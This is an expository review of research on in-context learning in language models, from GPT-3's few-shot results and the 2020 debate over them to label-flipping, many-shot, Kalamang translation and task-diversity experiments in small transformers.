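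Even so, GPT-3 may not have learned the general procedure for addition, which works equally well on any digits. A survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), notes that GPT-3 could add large numbers that probably appear often in text, such as 12345678 and 87654321, but did poorly on large numbers in general. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) describes a way to test for such effects in three other language models, whose training text was public. The method is to count how often each number below a million appears in that text and compare the counts with the models' few-shot accuracy. According to *Language Model Behavior*, accuracy on arithmetic correlates highly with how often the inputs appear. If GPT-3 worked in the same way, its skill was somewhere between memorized answers and a general rule, and a search for complete sums could not have detected this.

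### Unscrambling words

The word puzzles are better evidence of task learning. Brown and colleagues took the 10,000 most common English words of 5 to 14 letters and distorted them in five ways. GPT-3 had to recover the original word, and it succeeded this often, in per cent:

| Distortion | Example | No examples | One example | A hundred examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols or spaces between the letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
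| Letters shuffled, except the first two and last two | opoepnnt | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Letters rotated | lyinevitab | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Letters shuffled, except the first and last | criroptuon | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Letters reversed | stcejbo | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argues that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", because it could hardly do them without examples and such artificial tasks are unlikely to appear in the training text, although the researchers could not confirm this. Model size also mattered a great deal. With a hundred examples, the 13-billion-parameter model removed the inserted symbols correctly 27.3% of the time, and the smallest model 0.1%.

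There are two reasons for caution about the jump from 8% to 67%. Every puzzle used the same instruction, "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word", which is misleading when symbols separate the letters, because the letters are already in the right order. Some of the gain may therefore come from examples that corrected the instruction. The task may also be less unusual than it looks. Spammers have long put symbols between letters to get words past filters, so a large sample of the web could easily contain many words in this form.

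Reversal is the most informative failure. It is the simplest of the five rules to state, yet a hundred examples helped no more than one. This is likely because GPT-3 receives text in chunks that are often several letters long. To reverse a word, it has to break each chunk into letters and then build the answer from different chunks. Inserted symbols may make a word easier to process by splitting it into its letters. A rule that is short for a person can therefore be long for a network, which is the same problem with simplicity that arose in Solomonoff's theory.

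GPT-3 did better on other made-up tests. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, it got 53.7% right with no examples, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with twenty. College applicants averaged 57%, and guessing gives 20%. The 13-billion-parameter model stayed at about 53% however many examples it had. GPT-3 also used five invented words plausibly in sentences after being given their definitions. One was "screeg", to swing a sword at something. Children similarly pick up words from one explanation, but five sentences are too few to measure how reliably GPT-3 can do this.

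### Where examples did not help

GPT-3 did badly on tests that require comparing two pieces of text. On WiC, it scored 49.4% with 32 examples. On ANLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives 33%. With 50 examples, GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on ANLI's three rounds, and all the smaller models stayed close to chance.

Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3's strictly left-to-right processing might explain the low scores, since comparing two passages often means going back to the first. The prompts may also have contributed. The researchers had tried several phrasings for WiC without success, but a commenter on LessWrong later reported that Matt Brockman had closed half of the gap to fine-tuned models with better prompts and no fine-tuning. If so, a low score reflects how well a given prompt worked more than what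 GPT-3 could do.

### Did GPT-3 train on the test questions?

Brown and colleagues meant to remove all the benchmark questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they checked afterwards how much the remaining questions had affected GPT-3's scores. For each benchmark, they made a clean version without any question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, and compared GPT-3's score on the clean version with its score on the full benchmark.

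The check flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed on the clean versions. It flagged over 90% of the questions in three reading tests, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the question and answer. Scores fell by about 3 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, and on the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The training text contained 132 of the 273 Winograd questions in another format. The researchers marked both results with an asterisk. They left out several tests of text prediction because the training data contained almost all of the test text.

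This careful check makes it unlikely that GPT-3 copied answers wholesale. The clean questions might happen to be easier than the rest, which would hide an effect of memorisation, but that would have to happen on many benchmarks at once. However, the check detects only copies of particular questions, whereas the conjecture depends on whether GPT-3 had seen the *task* before. A benchmark can show no overlap even if the training text contains thousands of similar exercises.

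Brown and colleagues said they could not tell whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises patterns from training. They wrote in a footnote that their terms "remain agnostic" on the question. Among the limitations, they described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the model has trained on examples just like those in the test. Further along, it has met the same task in another format, and at the far end it learns a skill entirely from the prompt. They placed translation among the skills that come from training, and thought that word scrambling and tasks with invented words were especially likely to be learned from the prompt. They used "meta-learning" for the whole spectrum, so the word alone does not imply that the model learned a new skill.

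### The dispute in 2020

Shah's interpretation was close to what the researchers had hoped for. He thought language is so diverse that predicting it well requires adapting to the input, so a good language model will be a meta-learner even if nobody designs it as one. He took the faster rise of few-shot scores as a hint that larger models have more incentive to learn general reasoning. He found the arithmetic results most striking, because the ability appeared only in the largest models and the search had found so few sums that could have been memorised.

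For two-digit addition, one example raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.9% to 99.6%, and another 49 examples added less than half a point. These scores largely resolve his puzzle about why GPT-3 should need 50 examples to work out that the task was addition, when one ought to be enough.

The extra examples did help with harder sums, raising accuracy on three-digit addition from 65.5% to 80.4%. But one worked sum leaves little doubt about the task, so the extra ones must have helped in some other way. Two explanations fit the scores. The extra examples may have made GPT-3 better at adding, or they may have given it more evidence that it was continuing a text with correct sums, which would be recognition of the kind Xie and colleagues described.

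Shah did not mention that a smaller GPT-3 model, with 13 billion parameters, did worse at addition when given more examples. It got 73.0% of two-digit additions right with one example but only 55.5% with fifty, and its accuracy on three-digit addition fell from 15.4% to 8.4%. A Bayesian predictor should not do worse on average with more evidence about the task, provided the prompts resemble its training data. So with fifty examples, this model was not close to an ideal Bayesian predictor.

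In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern (2020) went further than Shah, arguing that GPT-3 had "learned to learn" because it trained on sufficiently varied data. He also proposed how this could happen. A large network contains a vast number of possible smaller solutions. Those that memorise do well early in training because they are quick to find. But no compact table can hold every sum in an internet-sized collection of text, so memorising solutions become too large, and eventually the simplest solution that predicts the text is to do the arithmetic. The same reasoning applies to learning procedures. When the text contains many procedures that differ slightly, learning each separately becomes inefficient, and a general procedure for learning them works better. On this view, GPT-2 was too small for that, or had not trained for long enough on enough data.

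Gwern also thought that GPT-3's benchmark scores understated its ability, because poor prompts and the division of text into chunks lowered them. The argument that perfect prediction requires intelligence had never convinced Gwern, because learning to predict that well might have required more text than exists, or models might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that these obstacles were not decisive.

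The account is plausible, and it agrees with the theory of mixtures about what good prediction requires. But nobody had looked inside GPT-3 for these competing solutions, and we cannot tell from its scores whether the variety of the text caused the change. Gwern's evidence about variety came from other systems, including game-playing agents that learned each level individually when trained on hundreds of levels but began to generalise when trained on thousands.

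The best-known criticism came from Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous machine-learning practitioner who published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* in late May 2020. He was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and thought language models were impressive. But he complained that GPT-3 was simply a bigger GPT-2, and that the paper claimed a new ability, few-shot learning, which it had barely investigated. Dozens of its graphs plotted scores against model size, but he found only two that plotted them against the number of examples. One of those, for SuperGLUE, was nearly flat after the first example. The scores support his criticism. GPT-3 gained 10.7 points from the first example and 4.3 from the next 31, and more than half of the first gain came from the change of answer format on WiC. On the other graph, for words with inserted symbols, further examples clearly helped.

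Nostalgebraist also thought that arithmetic was a bad test, because it could not easily distinguish between a model that already knew addition and one that was working it out from the examples. If GPT-3 had already learned addition from its training text, fifty examples would be pointless, since the fiftieth rules out only bizarre operations that look like addition 98% of the time. If it was instead working out what the plus sign meant, as if faced with an unknown formal system, that would be a remarkable general ability, and he doubted that a language model had it. He proposed testing GPT-3 on "fake arithmetic", in which the symbols follow made-up rules. A general reasoner should cope with this, but a model that knew only real arithmetic would fail.

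In the replies, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, saw the paper as confirming a previously untested prediction that scaling would continue to work. A commenter called dxu argued that GPT-3 could do several tasks that every smaller model had failed, and that such sudden gains were evidence of general reasoning. Dxu thought uneven results were to be expected, since tasks that are easy for people need not be easy for a transformer. Nostalgebraist replied that the graphs for individual tasks were often flat or noisy, unlike the smooth improvement in predicting text, so he saw no clear trend towards much better few-shot learning.

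Another commenter argued that because the weights do not change, any improvement from zero-shot to few-shot must come from a general ability to detect and repeat arbitrary patterns. This does not follow, because the weights were also fixed when the Romanian scores improved, and that improvement came from a skill GPT-3 already had. Others said that general reasoning was the simplest explanation, because it would account for the sums, the analogies and the invented words all at once. This argument has some force, but training on a large part of the web would also account for all of them, since that text contains many sums, analogies and definitions. Nostalgebraist accepted that the word puzzles might be relevant to general reasoning.

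In a later review of his own post, Nostalgebraist wrote that it "holds up well in hindsight" and that newer evidence tended to support it, though he withdrew some lesser points. He also said he had not realised at the time that OpenAI meant few-shot prompting as a practical way to use a model. Prompting later became standard, so he underestimated its usefulness. His argument about arithmetic does not depend on how useful prompting is, and it is still the best objection to treating GPT-3's scores as proof of task learning, because general reasoning and stored knowledge would not both predict the result he points to.

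### What the design can establish

The GPT-3 experiments cannot settle whether diverse training produces general reasoning and quick adaptation, because all eight models trained on the same mixture of text. The experiments don't show how a 175-billion-parameter model would have done after training on an equal amount of less varied text. The mixture they did use was not enough by itself, since the smallest model trained on just as much of it and could make almost no use of examples in its prompt.

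The results also don't establish that size matters rather than diversity. Size could work partly by letting a network learn more of the tasks in the same text. The layout of web text may also have been responsible, since pages often contain lists of similar items, which give a model practice at continuing a pattern regardless of how many different tasks there are.

Comparing GPT-2 with the smaller versions of GPT-3 comes closest to testing the effect of training data. On the reading test where GPT-2 scored 55, a version of GPT-3 with slightly fewer weights (1.3 billion) scored 65.3 without examples. Brown and colleagues had trained it on a broader collection of text, adding sources partly to increase diversity. But they also used more text and trained for longer, so any of these changes could explain the gain. Later groups isolated the effect of diversity with much smaller transformers.

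GPT-3 is much better evidence for sufficiency. Its training, like GPT-2's, did not reward adaptation as such, yet its answers improved, often greatly, when its input contained examples. Gradient descent can therefore produce a useful inner loop as a by-product, at least in a very large transformer trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. This is the best-supported part of Shah's "powerful demonstration". The GPT-3 results do not show how much of what happens in that loop is learning, which later researchers tested directly.

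GPT-3 certainly needed few examples to adapt. With 32 per task, it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, slightly ahead of the 69.0 of BERT-Large, an older model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. But the paper has no scores for a network that starts from random weights, which is the baseline for the speed claim. A LessWrong commenter suggested training such a network, of GPT-3's size, on a few hundred sums. It would almost certainly have done badly, but beating it would be evidence of quick *learning* only on tasks that GPT-3 did not already know, which rules out translation and probably most of SuperGLUE. The inserted-symbols task is the best candidate for one it did not know. One example raised the score on that task by 37 points, and the next 99 raised it by another 22. Since a single example makes the rule fairly obvious, the later gains probably came more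 from applying the rule better than from understanding it better.

Reach is the hardest of the four to judge. The made-up tasks were a sensible attempt to get outside the training data, but their designers could only guess what it contained. Word reversal does show a limit, since GPT-3 failed at a simple rule even with a hundred examples in the prompt. A stronger test would use a rule the experimenter invented, so that it cannot be in the training text. In reply to Nostalgebraist, one commenter proposed defining a new operation, @, through examples such as 3@7 = 8 and 4@4 = 3, and then asking for 2@7.

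## Tests of whether language models learn a task from examples or recognise it

Most researchers have kept an ordinary task and altered the examples, which is easier than inventing operations like @. For example, a prompt might contain sixteen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. If the model uses the examples only to recognise sentiment classification, wrong labels should have little effect on its answers, because the reviews and the two label words are enough to identify the task. A clear instruction should also work about as well as the examples. But if the model learns the rule from the examples, wrong labels should lead to wrong answers, and an instruction can replace the examples only if it states the rule.

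Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, wrote the first possibility as an equation. Let x be the new input, y its label, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ the inputs and labels in the examples. A model that only recognises the task satisfies

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The right-hand side contains all the inputs and labels, but not which label belongs to which input. Shuffling the labels among the reviews would therefore make no difference to such a model.

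A model might be able both to learn new tasks from examples and to recognise familiar ones, and use recognition whenever that is enough. So evidence that a model recognises a familiar task does not show that it cannot learn an unfamiliar one.

### Better instructions and random labels

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested the prediction about instructions. They thought examples mostly help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned, so they had two of the smaller GPT-3 models translate French into English. Curie, the larger of the two, scored 27.9 on BLEU with OpenAI's prompt format and ten examples. It scored 33.3 with no examples and a prompt that put "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. Adding ten examples to this prompt raised the score by only 0.1, and adding a single example lowered it to 27.6, because the model treated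 the example and the new sentence as parts of one story.

One weakness of the comparison is that Reynolds and McDonell got much lower scores from OpenAI's few-shot format than OpenAI had published. With 64 examples, OpenAI reported 36.4 for its model with 6.7 billion weights and 38.3 for the one with 13 billion, and it is unclear which one Curie was. Against either score, rewording the prompt closed most, but not all, of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot translation. GPT-3 had also already learned to translate, so the result is weak evidence about tasks it might not have learned, such as removing inserted symbols.

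Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested the prediction about labels by replacing each label in a prompt's sixteen examples with a random choice from the possible labels. They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, although they ran GPT-3 on only six of the datasets. Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, models usually scored much higher than they did without examples. In three of four comparisons, examples with wrong labels gave at least 92% of the improvement that correct examples gave.

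Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from unrelated text, most scores fell by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input. The examples had helped mainly by showing the kind of input text, the possible answers and the format.

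One of the six models, MetaICL, is particularly relevant to the conjecture because its outer loop explicitly trained it to adapt. It is GPT-2 trained further on many datasets, presented as in-context examples. Random labels lowered its score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than for the other models. Training for adaptation had apparently made it better at recognising tasks and even less dependent on the pairing of inputs with labels, probably because recognition was enough to do well on its training tasks.

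These results fitted the Bayesian theory of Xie and colleagues. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) reached a similar conclusion by a separate proof. It showed that a model trained on a mixture of tasks can pick up any of those tasks efficiently from examples, and that it does so more by identifying the task than by learning it.

However, the experiment with random labels makes models seem to rely on recognition more than they do. Several of the models were no better than chance on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their accuracy. Random labels are also right half the time in a two-way task. They remove the evidence for the usual rule without providing evidence for another one, so even a model that can learn a task from examples would do well to use the normal meaning of "positive".

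### Flipped and meaningless labels

Consistently wrong labels are a harder test, because they are evidence for a different rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels on all the examples, so that good reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive". They gave the models 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the original labels. A model that ignored the swap would keep its usual accuracy, while one that followed it perfectly would score close to 0%.

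Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than guessing, but that of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. OpenAI had not published that model's size, so it is hard to know what caused the larger drop. Google's PaLM models are better evidence because they had the same training data and differed only in size (8, 62 and 540 billion weights). Their accuracy fell as low as 31%, and again the larger models followed the examples.

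Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the model could learn which answer to give only from the pairing in the examples. This greatly reduced the accuracy of small models but had little effect on large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models stayed near chance and the largest did much better. Rong had tried something similar in 2021, using characters that were neither letters nor digits.

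Instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, improved the models' ability to learn new labels but strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of familiar labels even more. With meaningless labels, the tuned version of the smallest PaLM model beat the original by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, none of the tuned models fell below chance.

Pan and colleagues separated recognition from learning more systematically. They tested GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets, each in three versions. The version with correct labels allowed both recognition and learning, while the one with random labels allowed only recognition. For the third version, the researchers replaced the label words with numbers, which they reassigned at random for every prompt, so that the models could only learn the task from the examples.

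With random labels, accuracy was about the same for small and large models and for few and many examples. The smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With numbers as labels, accuracy rose with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct words. Accuracy rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Larger models were better at learning from the pairs, which helps to explain why few-shot scores had risen faster than zero-shot scores in the GPT-3 experiments.

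The models had little to learn, though. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to find out which of two symbols means good and which means bad. There are two possible pairings, so the examples have to supply one bit of information. With four classes there are 24 possible pairings, which take less than five bits to specify. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that a model might do this by linking the symbols to concepts from its training, and they thought one could call this an advanced form of task recognition.

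The models also did not treat the labels as an ordinary learning algorithm would. An algorithm that starts with no knowledge of English learns equally well whichever class is named "positive". *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse when the names were swapped. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities to recognise a task and to learn it from examples competed during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context performance. This makes it less likely that better recognition simply develops into learning.

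### Learning across several tasks and from many examples

Numerical problems require more than matching labels to classes. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) gave text-davinci-002 up to five "machines" in a row, each using a different straight-line formula to turn a number x into a number y. The model received up to five points per machine and had to predict the next y. Its predictions tended by default towards positive, rising lines, so the researchers used falling lines, with slopes around −2 and values around −100 at x = 0.

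The model's errors shrank as it saw more points from one machine, and they also shrank from one machine to the next. Coda-Forno and colleagues had it make predictions before it had seen any points from the next machine. After two machines it predicted falling lines, and after three its predicted value at x = 0 had moved to around −100. The model had adapted both to each line and to the family that the lines came from, which is a small version of the two loops, inside a single prompt. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) relates such biases to research on people, who also seem to prefer smooth and predictable functions.

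The same thing happened with two-armed bandits, in which the model had to choose between the two slot machines in each pair. Before the first pair, it estimated the average payout at about 545 points, when the true average was zero. After several pairs, its estimate was about 6.5, and it had become better at choosing the more profitable machine. After four pairs, it did as well as a simple strategy that always picks the machine with the better record so far, but a standard algorithm that also explores uncertain options still did slightly better.

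These experiments are better evidence of task learning than relabelled reviews, because the model had to estimate quantities that it could not have learned beforehand. It did not have to learn what a straight line is, though, and its training text must have contained many tables of numbers. On the first machine it matched Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, but the method was easy to match because its default settings assumed a value near zero at x = 0, when the true value was near −100.

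By 2024, some models could take hundreds of thousands of tokens as input, compared with GPT-3's 2,048. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, a Google DeepMind study by Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, used this space for hundreds or thousands of examples. Performance improved considerably on many kinds of task. According to VentureBeat's *DeepMind researchers discover impressive learning capabilities in long context LLMs*, accuracy with flipped or abstract labels approached accuracy with the normal ones when the model had enough examples. The model also learned to classify lists of numbers and to solve sequential parity, which is hard without specialised training. The researchers reported results comparable to fine-tuning.

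Steady gains over hundreds of examples are hard to explain as recognition alone. Picking one task out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, which a few dozen informative examples should supply. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), which used images as well as text, found that the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept rising on nine of ten datasets, by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the number of examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o improved less steadily. However, a longer prompt is more likely to contain an example that closely resembles the test question, so some of the gain may come from copying the nearest match.

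Agarwal and colleagues also found that prompts listing only problems, without solutions, could work very well, particularly on complex reasoning tasks. Such prompts contain no input-output pairs to learn from, so on those tasks they must have helped by bringing out abilities the model already had. Many-shot prompting can therefore produce learning, but a gain from it does not prove that the model learned the task. Learning from a thousand examples is also far from the quick adaptation described in the conjecture.

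### Combining familiar tasks

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, proposed the structured task hypothesis, which holds that a model learns many simple tasks in training and uses the examples to choose a sequence of them. The sequence can be new even if every step is familiar. For instance, a model might classify a review and then replace the answer with a related word. This view falls between the two alternatives they compared it with. One is that the model only selects a task it has already learned, and the other is that training has given it a general learning algorithm which it applies to the examples.

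They first replaced the label words with random tokens. No training document is likely to pair reviews with those tokens, so a model that could only select known tasks would have to guess. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA2 started near chance but rose above 80% as the number of examples grew. On two of three datasets, it eventually matched its performance with normal labels. This is good evidence that the model was not just selecting known tasks.

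Li and colleagues next left the labels alone and applied a fixed substitution to the text of the reviews. They argued that a general learning algorithm should learn this task about as easily, since the substitution preserved the connection between inputs and labels. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored about 50% after training on the same examples, compared with 41% for guessing. LLaMA2 scored near or below the level of guessing, even when the examples filled its whole input.

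Li and colleagues took this as evidence against the meta-learning hypothesis, but it counts only against the version in which a network has a learning algorithm that works on any input. A network could still have a learning procedure that depends on familiar features. The substitution made everything the model knew about English useless, and even logistic regression learned little from the examples that remained. The theory of shared features predicts the same difference, since learned features help only with tasks that still use them.

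To test their hypothesis, Li and colleagues examined the last step separately. They showed the model category names paired with other words, then asked for the partner of one of those names. On a dataset with many categories, LLaMA2 scored 95.8% when the partners were synonyms, 84.5% when they were antonyms and 59.8% when they were random tokens. Linear regression could learn nearly all the random pairings perfectly. Looking up the answer in the prompt would have worked equally well for every kind of partner, so the model was evidently not just doing that.

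Across 500 random pairings, the model's score on the pairing alone correlated modestly (0.34 to 0.42) with its score on the full classification task, which is consistent with a two-step process. Li and colleagues also showed that a seemingly arbitrary pairing can be a series of familiar steps. They got from "positive" to "tang" and from "negative" to "or" by moving repeatedly from a word to one of its synonyms. LLaMA2 still scored above 90% on such pairings, although its performance generally declined as the series got longer.

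The hypothesis explains why models can learn some new tasks and fail on others that are formally similar. But it is hard to refute, because almost any pairing can be broken down into a long enough series of familiar steps. Li and colleagues also tested only one family of models. If the hypothesis is right, it would partly support the claim about reach, because a model that knew a hundred operations could form a million sequences of three. The model still couldn't learn a task that required an operation it had never practised.

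### Translating a language from a grammar book

Another way to rule out recognition is to test models on a real task that is missing from their training data. Tanzer and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language*, chose Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They asked language models to translate between Kalamang and English using materials that included a field linguist's grammar, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 pairs of translated sentences. A model that could translate using the grammar's explanations would be learning from stated rules, as an adult student might.

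Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the grammar contains more than a thousand translated examples. They separated these from the explanations and tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 sentences. The scores below use chrF++, which measures how much a translation's letters and words overlap with those of a reference version, on a scale from 0 to 100.

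| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The translated examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they worked as well alone as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher. Aycock and colleagues attributed that difference to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, the score rose roughly in line with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt, and the whole book fitted this pattern. The explanations alone also helped, probably because they contain many Kalamang words, but a plain list of words helped more.

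Aycock and colleagues then fine-tuned a specialised translation model, with 1.3 billion weights, on the translated examples. After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini's score with the whole book. It did worse translating into English, scoring 28.6.

Recognition cannot explain the rise from 11 to 34, because the model had seen practically no Kalamang in training. It did learn from the prompt, but mostly words and phrases it could reuse, which takes much less reasoning than building sentences from grammatical rules. Grammar was more useful in other tasks. For example, adding a long list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English to the translated examples improved Gemini's ability to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones by up to 3 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now old, and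 stronger models may make better use of the grammatical explanations.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have also reached conclusions between the two extremes. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, concluded that in-context learning is more than memorising the training text but falls short of an independent algorithm for manipulating symbols.

De Wynter (2025, revised February 2026) ran a much larger test in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* He argued that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning, because examples can lead a model to a rule that works on new cases, but that only experiments can show how well it learns. He used tasks with exact formal rules, which avoid most of the problems of word meaning. He gave four language models nine families of these tasks, with up to 100 examples, and collected 1.89 million predictions from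 each model, according to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the paper.

Accuracy rose steadily with more examples, and the differences between models and between prompt styles shrank. This agrees with the many-shot results and is further evidence that examples do more than identify a task. But the models relied on regularities in the prompt, so they did worse when the test cases came from a different distribution, especially when they wrote out their reasoning first. They also did well on some tasks and badly on others with a similar formal structure. De Wynter concluded that the models' ability to generalise to unseen tasks is limited. This is evidence against the claim about reach, because a general reasoner that has worked out a rule should be able to apply it to unfamiliar cases.

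Min and colleagues' finding still holds for short prompts with familiar label words and errors that follow no pattern, but it does not extend to large models with consistent labels or hundreds of examples. The link between task learning and model size also needs qualifying, since even the smallest LLaMA2 model, with 7 billion weights, scored well above chance when the labels were random tokens. Most of the label experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Current assistants have had much more training after pretraining, and the PaLM results suggest that this could make them better at learning new labels but worse at overriding familiar meanings.

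## Small transformers trained on controlled numbers of tasks

Tests on finished language models don't establish whether task diversity causes adaptability. Researchers who generate the training tasks themselves can test this directly, though only in small transformers and on artificial problems. They vary only the number of training tasks, then check whether the network can learn a task it wasn't trained on.

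### Regression with a limited set of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran the cleanest experiment of this kind. A task was a list of eight numbers, w, and an input x was another list of eight. The correct answer was

$$y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$$

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and then adds some random noise ε with variance σ² = 0.25.

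Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks from a normal distribution and trained a network on those tasks only. For each training sequence, they picked one of the M tasks at random and generated 16 new examples of it. The network predicted each y from the examples before it, and gradient descent reduced its squared error. The main network had eight layers and GPT-2's design. Every run used 128 million training sequences, whether they came from a handful of tasks or a million. The researchers then tested the network on new examples of its training tasks and on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

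They compared the network with two ideal predictors. One of them assumes that the current task must be one of the M training tasks. This is the Bayesian mixture from learning theory, and no predictor can have a lower training loss. It estimates the task as a weighted average of the training tasks $w_1, \dots, w_M$:

$$\hat w_{\text{discrete}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e_i\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e_i}, \qquad e_i = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2\Big)$$

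The sum over j covers the examples so far, so a training task gets a large weight if it fits them well. The other predictor is ridge regression, which assumes that the task could be any draw from the normal distribution:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here each row of X is one input, y contains the answers and I is the identity matrix. The formula is linear regression with the coefficients pulled slightly towards zero, and it does not contain the training tasks.

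### An example with two training tasks

A one-dimensional example shows the difference between the discrete estimator and ridge regression. Suppose the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and the first example is x = 1, y = 0.3. The error is 0.7 for w = 1 and 1.3 for w = −1, so their weights are exp(−0.49/0.5) = 0.375 and 0.034. After normalizing these weights, the discrete estimator assigns a probability of about 92% to w = 1 and 8% to w = −1, so its estimate is 0.83. Ridge regression gives 0.3/(1 + 0.25) = 0.24.

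Suppose the true task is w = 0.3, which was not in training, and that further examples also have x = 1 and answers averaging 0.3.

| Examples | Discrete estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

With more examples, ridge regression approaches the correct answer, 0.3. The discrete estimator can only choose among the tasks on its list, which doesn't include 0.3, so it converges on the nearest one, 1. After 16 examples, its error is more than twice what it was with none.

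The discrete estimator is more accurate on training tasks. If the true task is w = 1 and the first example is x = 1, y = 1, it estimates w as 0.999, while ridge regression estimates 0.8. Training rewards performance on training tasks, so it favours the discrete estimator for any finite M. In this report's terms, a network that behaves like the discrete estimator recognises tasks, and one that behaves like ridge regression learns them.

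### A threshold in the number of tasks

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed almost exactly like the discrete estimator, doing as well as possible on those tasks but badly on new ones. With more tasks it behaved more like ridge regression, and with 2^15 (32,768) it matched ridge regression on new tasks, including tasks halfway between two training tasks. The discrete estimator still did much worse on new tasks with that many training tasks, so the network's success was not just a result of its training tasks covering the space of possible tasks.

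The most surprising result came when Raventós and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the number of training sequences without adding tasks. With 2^14 tasks or fewer, the extra data made the network more like the discrete estimator, as expected, since that estimator has the lowest training loss. But with 2^15 tasks or more, it made the network more like ridge regression and better at new tasks, even though the discrete estimator still had lower training loss. They therefore put the threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

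This is strong evidence for the causal claim in this setting. With the total amount of data fixed, adding tasks also means less practice on each, so the lack of repetition might matter more than the variety. The result of doubling the data for 2^15 tasks counts against that explanation. Each task then gets about 7,800 sequences, as many as each of 2^14 tasks had before. If repetition were what mattered, the network should have moved towards the discrete estimator, but it moved away from it.

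To check whether the network had trained for too short a time to memorise 32,768 tasks, the researchers trained a smaller, four-layer network on up to eight times as much data. Its threshold was lower, between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and the extra training did not change it. With few tasks, the small network first approached ridge regression and then moved back towards the discrete estimator. Doubling the number of tasks delayed this reversal by nearly 40%. Above the threshold, the network did not move back during training, and it progressed much like a network trained on a new task in every sequence. It might still reverse after far more training, because the training was finite and the learning rate fell to zero.

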